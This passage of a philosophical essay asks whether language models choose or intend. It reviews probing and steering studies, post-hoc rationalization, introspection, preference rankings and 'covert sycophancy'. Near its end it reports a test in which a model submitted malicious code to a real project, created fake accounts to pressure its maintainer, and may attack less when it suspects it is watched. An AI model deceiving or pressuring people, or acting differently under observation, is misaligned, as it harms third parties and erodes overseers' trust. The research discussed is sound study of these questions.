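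Li and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. In the preference-trained model's answers, the most common string of ten words or so appeared in about 60 of the 100, and long shared passages often came in the same order. The base model's answers shared much less, even after the researchers adjusted the settings so that both models' texts were about equally varied overall. So in the preference-trained model, the outline of an answer often stayed the same across hundreds of separate draws.

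They suggest that any system that acts over a long period has to keep its own future fairly predictable. A person who intends to catch a train tomorrow, for example, can predict being at the station. But the model's outline may be stable only because the model learned that answers to a certain question usually cover certain points. Stability isn't enough to show an intention, since a form letter is even more stable. To find out whether something like an intention controls the output, researchers would have to look for it in the activations before the model writes anything, and then change it.

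### Reasons and corrections

Keshet writes that sampling "is not used during training", and that a model learns without generating text by itself or repeatedly correcting itself. This is true of ordinary pre-training, in which the model always continues from the real preceding words rather than its own output, but not of how developers now train models to reason.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes three ways of doing this. In the simplest, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), developers have the model answer a set of problems, train it on the correct answers, and repeat the process with the new version. In another, GRPO, they compare several attempts at the same problem. If one attempt out of four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. The correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and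 the others are 0.25 below it. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely and those in the others less likely.

This training depends on sampling, because the model must produce varied attempts to find one that works. The training undermines Keshet's claim that the training objective encodes only statistical regularities in language. If a program checks whether an answer to a sum is correct, truth is part of the objective, at least for problems a program can check.

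Keshet discusses reasoning models, but mostly describes methods in which outside software does the selecting. In one, self-consistency, a model answers the same question many times and the software takes the most common answer. Keshet is right that counting votes is not weighing reasons. But many newer models write one long chain of thought, and can find and correct a mistake partway through it without any vote.

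Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 and writes 404. It then writes that the answer must end in 8, since 7 × 4 is 28. It starts again and gets 408. The fact about the last digit is a good reason to reject 404. If the model started again *because* it had written down that fact, it responded to a reason in the sense that compatibilists usually care about. The written steps alone don't prove this, since a model could produce the correction as a habit of style. Researchers could test it by changing the written statement about the last digit and seeing whether the model still rejects 404.

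Liu, who builds systems that prove mathematical theorems, reports that in current models "self-checking suppresses errors only mildly". One of these systems, Rethlas, therefore uses two agents. The first writes a proof, and the second, which has not seen how the first arrived at it, lists the errors and gaps. The first then revises the proof until the second finds nothing wrong. On a problem about algebraic groups, the model GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof by itself. Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, proved the result in 44 minutes, with only a faulty citation to fix.

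The system as a whole clearly corrects itself repeatedly. It is less clear that a single model does, because separate software passes the criticisms back and forth. But Liu points out that human authors also tend to believe their own proofs, which is why mathematicians rely on referees. So if being bad at spotting its own errors showed that a model doesn't respond to reasons, it would show the same about mathematicians.

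Another of Liu's cases supports Keshet a little more. Rethlas found a counterexample to a conjecture about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of independence. It did not identify that the same construction was also relevant to a second well-known conjecture. Human mathematicians worked out the general method and used it to refute both. Rethlas responded to reasons that helped with the problem it had, but apparently not to reasons for caring about anything else. That looks like a limit on its goals, and a person who solves only the problem they are given still makes choices in solving it.

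Keshet could accept all of this and say that a model must also recognize a reason *as* a reason. It is hard to know what would count as evidence of such recognition. Writing "this is a good reason to start again" would not be enough for Keshet, because a model can reproduce such a sentence from its training text. If recognition requires a subject to whom the reason means something, then the claim that models can't weigh reasons follows from the claim that they lack intrinsic intentionality and is not a separate argument.

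Keshet makes a better case about commitment. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking one in another. Keshet says that it has no capacity to reconcile the two. That is probably too strong, because a current model that has both statements in front of it can try to reconcile them, and may withdraw one. But unless the surrounding software saves the first conversation, the model cannot hold itself in the second to what it said in the first. A commitment requires holding oneself to it later, whereas a choice can be made in a moment. Sacks's patient Jimmie G., who could not form new memories, would have had trouble keeping a promise, but presumably he could still choose between tea and coffee.

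## A reasoning model's decision to use a tool

Testing whether an intention controls the next word a model writes in a letter is hard because many words could come next. The decision to use a tool, such as a search engine, is easier to study because, for each request, the model either writes a command for the surrounding software to run or doesn't. Researchers can therefore look for an internal state that predicts the decision, then change that state to see whether the decision changes.

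Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this with Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models that write out a chain of thought before they act. They wanted to know whether such models decide first and think afterwards. They took most of their requests from When2Call, a set of test questions that each come with a list of available tools. In about 57 per cent of cases, the right response is to call a tool. In the rest, it is to answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help, and the researchers counted all of these as "no tool". They built a second test from BFCL, another collection, by combining simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that none of the listed tools fit.

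### Reading the decision early

Esakkiraja and colleagues recorded the model's activations at nine points, from just before the first token of reasoning to just after the last. At each point they trained a probe that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model will call a tool. They trained the probes on whether the model went on to call a tool, regardless of whether it should have.

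The study measured a probe's success by AUROC, which is how often the probe gives a higher score to a request where the model called a tool than to one where it didn't. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Before the model had written any reasoning, AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both tests, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. When the two differed, either the decision had changed during the reasoning or the early prediction was wrong.

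These scores are not so surprising, because by then the model has processed the whole request and the list of tools. If a user asks about the weather and the list includes a weather service, a call is easy to predict. The probe might therefore be detecting that a suitable tool exists rather than a decision to use it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a probe at the end of the prompt that detects whether a task needs a tool, not whether the model will call one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses separate probes for need and for action. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the action probe scored at least 0.4 across much of nearly every model tested. So probes can detect a signal for the action itself, though imperfectly.

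### Changing the decision

To steer the models, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before a tool call and subtracted the average activations before any other response. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations should make a tool call more likely, and subtracting it should make one less likely. They tested each model on 100 new requests for each direction on each benchmark. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting.

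| Model | Test | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent, depending on the model and the test. No decisions flipped when the researchers instead used a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, so not just any disturbance produces the effect.

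Preventing calls tests one half of List's condition of causal control, that the action would not happen without the state, and inducing calls tests the other half. By this standard, the state had considerable control over Qwen's calls on When2Call and much less over GLM's, unless the steering was too weak to remove the state in GLM. Other researchers have found similar results. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering changed which tool a model called in 56 to 78 per cent of the tool pairs tested, across eight models. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a single adjustable setting that makes calls more or less frequent.

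But the changes to the activations were very large. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' formula, a strength of 1 would turn the average "no tool" state into the average "tool" state. Their strongest setting was 12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL, and a model may never reach such a state by itself. At a strength of 4, only 6 to 16 per cent of Qwen's decisions flipped when it reasoned first. The steering also continued while the model wrote, so the flips don't show that the decision was fixed before the reasoning began.

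### What the models wrote after a flip

In one test, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen replied that it couldn't play the song. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the request was about playing music and not about volume, then that it should set the volume to 100. In another test, the user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and a tool for finding one was available. When steered away from a tool call, Qwen wrote almost three times as much as without steering, much of it about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and ended with a request for more details.

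Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort the changes in reasoning into six categories. For the calls induced in Qwen on When2Call, the two judges chose the same category for 58 flips. In 53 of these, Qwen's reasoning included invented support for the call, such as a default value or a wish the user hadn't expressed. In the other five, the reasoning mentioned an obstacle but gave weak grounds for dismissing it. The judges also agreed on 27 prevented calls, 18 of which mainly showed longer hesitation. The researchers' term for what models often do after a flip, "rationalization", therefore fits the induced calls better than the prevented ones.

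Esakkiraja and colleagues warn that written reasoning can be a misleading guide to why a model acted. But the reasoning may do more than justify a decision already made. If that were all it did, switching it off should have made little difference to the steering. Instead, steering induced calls on When2Call 29 per cent of the time with Qwen's reasoning off, compared with 62 per cent with it on. Perhaps the steering had more tokens to act on when the model reasoned. Or perhaps the invented support helped to cause the call, because the model continues from whatever it has already written.

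### Answers that come before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether a model's answer to a yes-or-no question could be predicted before it began reasoning. The study used five small models trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason. The questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible. Just before the model began its reasoning, a probe could predict its final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on the logic questions. Writing out the steps generally helped most on the logic questions, which suggests that the models often worked out those answers as they wrote.

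Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed no more than 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a version containing a mistake changed 52 to 78 per cent of answers about anachronisms, but 10 to 38 per cent of answers about social behaviour. This is close to the test suggested for a model that corrects its own arithmetic. Written reasons can evidently override an early answer, even when the model could have reached that answer without them.

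Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. In one case, the steered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In another, it correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that this was implausible. Cox and colleagues take cases like the second as evidence that steering can change an answer without the written reasons causing the change. But they kept steering until the model had given its answer, and acknowledge that this may have affected the answer directly. A judge model also classified 108 of 200 wrong answers produced by steering as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, so much of the reasoning was bad rather than a skilful defence of a fixed answer.

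They had less success with GPT-OSS 20B, which *is* a reasoning model. Its early answers were harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought. The tool-calling models were easier to steer, possibly because the prompt often makes it obvious whether a tool fits.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a mistake first seen in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive because the car must be there. Jo gave the question to Qwen3-8B, a model that anyone can download, 210 times with five different sets of instructions. It recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Letting it reason at length helped only slightly.

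To test whether the answer was present early, Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68 per cent), compared with 17 per cent for activations from unrelated text. The 15 included five of the six runs that ended with "drive", so reasoning may occasionally override an early preference. Jo calls these results preliminary. They come from one question and one layer of one model, and the oracle was very sensitive to wording. When tested on activations from the recommendation itself, it was right 2 times out of 16 with one question and 11 times with another.

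Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment using the model's output probabilities rather than a probe. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct questions such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write five short lines ending in a verdict. At each token before the verdict, they calculated the model's probabilities for a "yes" verdict and a "no" verdict, and took the natural logarithm of their ratio. If "yes" has 88 per cent of the combined probability and "no" has 12 per cent, the measure is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or about 2. They count the model as committed from the point where it favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and never switches again.

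On average, the model committed to its verdict 17 to 31 tokens before stating it, depending on the version of the task. In the basic version, it stated the verdict after about 43 tokens, so it committed after about 26, when it had written more than half of its reply. Committing before the answer therefore doesn't show that the model decided before reasoning. The model also committed early to eight of its wrong answers, so the measure tracks what the model is going to say, whether or not it is true.

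Zhang and colleagues note that their measure depends on the wording of the possible verdicts and can identify the moment of commitment only in retrospect. They used short, fixed formats and always took the most probable token. In a stricter repeat, commitment still came before the verdict, but by fewer tokens. Steering could shift the model's preference slightly but did not reliably change its final answer, so the results are better evidence of when an answer becomes stable than of what controls it.

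### Planning a rhyme

A state that controls a single yes-or-no action might be little more than a switch, whereas a plan should also affect the steps that lead to the goal. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported something like a plan in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" was present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity and added activity representing "green", the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a new target word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half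 of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it, as the Anthropic team found with "rabbit". Being able to read the future word from the model's activations isn't enough, because a program that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but plans nothing. They tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest, with 14 billion connection strengths, represented "accountant" in advance, which led it to write "an" rather than "a". When the models completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

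Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when it wrote. This is good evidence that a probe can read something a model doesn't use. Jacopin tested four much smaller models by replacing their activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This suggests that small models mostly choose a rhyme when they reach it, though Jacopin doesn't regard the result as a refutation of the work on Claude, since the models and tools were different.

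### Intended and unintended words

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) tested whether Claude models can tell a word they intended from one that someone else put in their reply. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then filled in its reply with a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically answered that it was an accident.

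Lindsey then repeated the test but added activity representing "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often. Sometimes it said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason the word had come to mind. Adding an unrelated word served as a control, and adding "bread" after the reply had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to rely partly on a record of what it was about to say, not only on whether the word fits the conversation. But it can also accept an inserted intention as its own.

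The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other models. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named a concept that Lindsey had added to their activations only about 20 per cent of the time, even with the best settings.

Later studies partly support these findings. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers let a model choose its own topic, then replaced its stored activations for the user's message with those from a message that called for a different topic, such as haggis. In all eight subject areas tested, they could get the model to wrongly say that someone else had written the start of its answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models were also more likely to identify inserted text as foreign if its style didn't match their own, which they could do without any record of an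 intention.

Repeats of the test with added concepts gave mixed results. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials.

### Does a made-up reason count against choice?

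Suppose a manager decides to hire a friend's son, then writes a memo praising his qualifications. The memo is misleading about why the son got the job, but the manager still chose him. The misleading explanation would count against this being a choice only if none of the manager's beliefs or goals had caused the decision. Deciding before thinking of reasons doesn't count against choice either. Someone offered coffee may know at once that they want it and think of reasons only if asked.

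If a model makes up its reasons, though, we lose some of the evidence that it chooses, because its written reasoning is where it most clearly appears to have reasons. If Qwen's stated reasons for setting the volume to 100 didn't cause the tool call, something else did, and we need to know whether it was anything like a belief or a goal. The steering experiments show that the model's state affects its action, but List's condition requires that state to be intentional.

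The state in the tool experiments could be at least three things. It could represent that one of the tools suits the request, which would make it similar to a belief. It could be closer to a desire to use a tool. Or it could simply make the tokens that begin a tool call more likely, without representing anything about the request. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes found general concepts, such as "implausible", rather than a representation of the answer itself. If so, when a model answers "no" because it represents a sentence as implausible, the state behind its answer is more like a belief than a mechanism that only makes "no" more likely.

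If the state in the tool experiments is like a belief, steering could have made the model represent the volume tool as suitable. Its bad argument about "Baby Shark" may then have reflected that change rather than hidden the real cause of its choice. Researchers could test this by steering the model in the same way and asking whether any of its tools can play a song. If it answered that the volume tool could, the state would look more like a belief. If its answer stayed correct and only its tool calls changed, the state would look more like a switch for tool calls.

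## Do a language model's choices fit together?

A belief affects more than one kind of behaviour, so asking a steered model whether any of its tools can play a song would test for belief. Someone who believes a shop is shut will stay away, tell a friend not to bother, and be surprised to see customers inside. Desires and intentions also have many effects, and they usually last. A person who wants to move to Spain has some tendency to learn Spanish and avoid signing a long lease, and will probably still want to move a week later.

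A choice can come from a passing desire, such as a craving for coffee, so choosing doesn't require lifelong consistency. But if a model's preference reverses when someone swaps the order of the options, that preference explains little about what the model picks.

### Beliefs in a text file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that most theories of belief and desire apply to some existing AI systems. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores observations, goals and plans as text. In 2023 Park and colleagues put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The software recorded what each agent observed and had the model score these memories for importance. It then gave the relevant ones back to the model, which drew general conclusions and planned the agent's day. One agent, which started with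 the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

Many dispositionalists hold that wanting something is being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to have such dispositions. Interpretationists, including Dennett with his intentional stance, ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system makes sense of its behaviour. It would be hard to explain the party planner's many conversations without mentioning the party. Representationalists require internal states that have content and cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent meets this requirement too, because the English sentences in its memory can be true or false and affect what it does.

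Some theories give a different answer because they tie belief or desire to conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so an agent that behaves correctly but has no experiences would be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so an agent that can't feel pleasure can't want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act from duty without any pleasure. They add that we could plausibly know visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

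Functionalists also disagree about what defines a belief. Followers of David Lewis define it by everyday assumptions about what beliefs do, and Park's team designed the agents to fit those assumptions. Psychofunctionalists define it by its role in the best scientific account of human cognition, and a text file may not play that role.

The argument from representationalism is the least secure. A shopping list also contains meaningful words and affects what someone buys, but its intentionality is only derived. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need the agent's sentences to have intrinsic intentionality, and Searle would deny that they do.

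The party planner's consistency also came largely from outside the model, because its designers wrote the goal and the software kept supplying it. A model without stored memories starts every conversation from the same trained network, but only experiments can show whether it has the same preferences each time.

### An essay about Putin

People who argue for a view they reject often move towards it, especially if they think they did so by choice. Psychologists usually explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would show the same pattern.

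In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about an unrelated topic in statistics. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic record and vision, each on a seven-point scale. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay. The two Putin groups differed by 3.8 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of research on people.

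The second study used 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could freely choose a side, but that they already had plenty of essays on one side and needed essays on the other. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | Ordered | Told it could choose |
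|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The shift, measured from the unrelated essays, was about a third larger in both directions when GPT-4o had been told it could choose. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't explain the result. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), the team confirmed the finding with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

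Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self. They say that the results don't show consciousness or free will, and that the most likely explanation is "emergent mimicry" of human behaviour. The researchers told the model which essay they needed, so the study shows how GPT-4o responds to being told that it has a choice, but doesn't show that it had one.

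Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of having the model write it. The ratings still moved in the direction of the essay. A model's output depends on all the preceding text, whoever wrote it, so they see no need to explain the shift with a sense of self.

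This is a strong objection to treating the basic shift as dissonance, since nobody needs to justify an essay that someone else wrote. But Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between ordered and "chosen" essays. They point out that small changes in wording often have large and puzzling effects on language models, and that the word "choose" may be an example. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only mimicry, and that new data undermine the critics' evidence.

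Whatever explains the shift, it made GPT-4o's ratings more consistent with the essay it had just written and less consistent with the ratings it gave in other conversations. Someone with a settled opinion of Putin should keep it after writing an essay on request, particularly if told to ignore the essay. People's opinions also shift after writing such essays, though usually by much less.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

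Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistency across thousands of separate questions. They gave 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, pairs of outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose the outcome they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". They were asked each question in both orders, to allow for models that favour whichever option comes first.

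They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks all 500 outcomes and predicts the answers. Their method assumes that the value of an outcome varies randomly around an average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here μ is an outcome's average value, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and the square root is 1, the model should pick the first outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

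A model has no such ranking if it prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When these models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

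Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their best-known example is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this rate by fitting a curve for each country in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved. If two countries' curves both have a slope of 1 and one is 2.3 units higher, one life in the country with the higher curve is worth ten in the other, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. A modest difference in utility can thus imply an extreme exchange rate, even if the model never accepted that trade directly. Mazeika and colleagues also say that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright.

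### Changing the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries. When it had to choose, it ranked lives in some countries above lives in others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. It answered "no preference" for every pair when that option was available.

These results are compatible. A shopper choosing between two tins of tomatoes may always take the one with the red label and still say truthfully that either would do. That consistency doesn't show that the shopper would pay ten times as much for the red label. GPT-4o's forced answers may similarly reflect weak associations. But its neutral answer isn't necessarily more sincere, since training may have taught it that this is the acceptable thing to say.

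Khan and colleagues also gave survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In another test, the models compared cover letters rewritten to sound, for instance, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preferences changed if they had to give reasons first, and also changed on three of six cultural dimensions when the researchers told them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

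People's survey answers also depend on wording and format. But if reversing a scale changes a model's answer, the answer is poor evidence of a value that could explain its choices elsewhere. Khan and colleagues accept that models may have stable preferences in some narrower areas. Mazeika's team reduced the problem by averaging over both orders. This can reveal a weak tendency, but it doesn't show that the tendency would hold for a different kind of question.

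### Repeats on newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, has applied the exchange-rate method to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, among others. *Utility Engineering*'s main finding has held up on several newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back for testing.

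Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They had each model write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

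The models were capable of better work, since telling them to make a strong effort produced the better entry 77 per cent of the time. What the sponsor would fund also affected their work. When the money would go to something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for which no outcome was specified.

A person who slightly prefers one charity to another might write equally well for both. But Zhou and Ackerman report that models did no better work when offered even a highly ranked outcome than when offered none. This is a serious problem for calling the rankings desires, at least for a dispositionalist, because wanting something should make someone more likely to act to bring it about. The models may not have believed that the sponsor was real, but that would not easily explain why the harmful causes made their work worse. Perhaps those causes triggered a trained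 reluctance to help with harm, while training had not connected the rankings to effort.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of preferences that affect behaviour. They tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and made each model do the task it picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, whose preferences also formed fewer cycles.

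Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not welcome. The reported effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids the unwelcome truth without saying anything false.

Wang and colleagues let models write freely, then composed questions to which those texts would be good answers. In their strongest finding, nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others. The models may like certain subjects, but a simpler explanation could be that they pick questions whose answers resemble text they were already likely to produce. Either explanation fits the researchers' definition of a preference as a disposition to choose. Choice in the strict sense would require the disposition to come from something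 like a desire.

Stability also depends on what researchers measure. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared more than 1.2 million decisions by five models in five deployment contexts. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by large factors. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences measured with standard tests didn't consistently explain what models did in strategic games. So a model may reliably prefer one outcome to another even though the strength of that preference varies, and the preference may not guide what the model does in a new task.

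### An attack that the model called harmful

In July 2026, a model's actions affected someone outside the experiment. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

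The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said attacking would be harmful.

The model could have believed its answer and still acted against it, since people also do things they sincerely think are wrong. A smoker may believe smoking is harmful but light another cigarette because the desire to smoke is stronger. That belief still influences what the smoker does at times, such as when they try to cut down. The comparison works only if the model's view of harm also influences its actions at least sometimes. In these replays, information that should have made the harm more vivid didn't have that influence. The model may have produced its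 disapproving answer only because someone asked a moral question.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In the ordinary sense of the word, a dishonest person believes that something is false and tries to make someone else believe it. To be dishonest in this sense, Mythos 5 would have needed to internally represent the accounts as fake and to use them because the maintainer might think they belonged to real people.

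That doesn't require any view about harm, so the model could still have been dishonest despite the gap between what it said and what it did. The fake accounts are fairly good evidence that it was, because they could pressure the maintainer only if they seemed to belong to independent people. Researchers could get better evidence by varying what the maintainer knows. If the model stopped making accounts once the maintainer could see that they were fake, it would seem to be tracking the maintainer's beliefs and trying to exploit them. If it kept making them, it might only be repeating a pattern from descriptions of earlier attacks.

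A weaker sense of "dishonesty" would cover any behaviour that reliably misleads people and that training or instructions have encouraged. This sense is enough to decide what safeguards a developer needs, but it doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive.

### Model, character or system?

*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, compares a chatbot to an actor who improvises a part. The training text contains many kinds of characters, and the model continues a conversation as a character that fits it would. If the model plays a deceptive character, we can describe the character's lies without supposing that the model wants to deceive.

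Shanahan illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can say that it has thought of something and answer every question, but if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers, so it seems never to have settled on one. A reasoning model could avoid this by writing "teapot" in its chain of thought at the start, and that word would then fix its later answers.

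The role-play view explains much of the inconsistency in the experiments. Telling a model to be a career coach or a hiring manager gives it a different part, so it isn't surprising if its preferences change. *Jointly Modeling Preferences* found that instructions to adopt a persona produced distinguishable broad priorities, though their strength varied between models and games. The view also explains the Putin study, since someone who has just praised a leader is likely to go on praising him. It doesn't explain as easily why rankings stay stable across thousands of separate questions, unless the model is playing the same character in nearly all of them.

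That is quite plausible, because developers train a chatbot to behave as one particular assistant. But it matters less that a model is playing a part the more constantly it plays it. We can tell what an actor who plays a miser really wants from how they behave offstage, where they may be generous. Shanahan and his co-authors hold that a language model has no hidden self with its own agenda. If so, the model has no other desires to contrast with the character's, and a functionalist could say that a model that always acts as if it wants something does want it.

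We also can't attribute everything to a fictional character, because the malicious code from Mythos 5 reached a real project. Nobody dies when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but an actor who stabbed a colleague with a real knife couldn't blame Hamlet. The candidates for what produced the code are the network alone and the whole system, including the surrounding software that van Duijn and colleagues call a "harness".

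We can often tell whether a preference belongs to the model or to the whole system by changing the model or the stored files while keeping the other the same. If someone deleted the Valentine's Day party from the Smallville agent's files, the goal would disappear even though the model was the same. If they kept the files and swapped in another capable model, the agent would probably go on planning the party, so the goal belongs to the whole system. The reluctance to answer questions with unwelcome truths, by contrast, appears in models with no stored goals, so it is better to ascribe it to the model.

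The attack on the software project depended on both. The model couldn't have created accounts without internet access, and newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute tested them, which suggests that the neural network also made a difference. Those models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less because they had better values or because they thought someone was watching.

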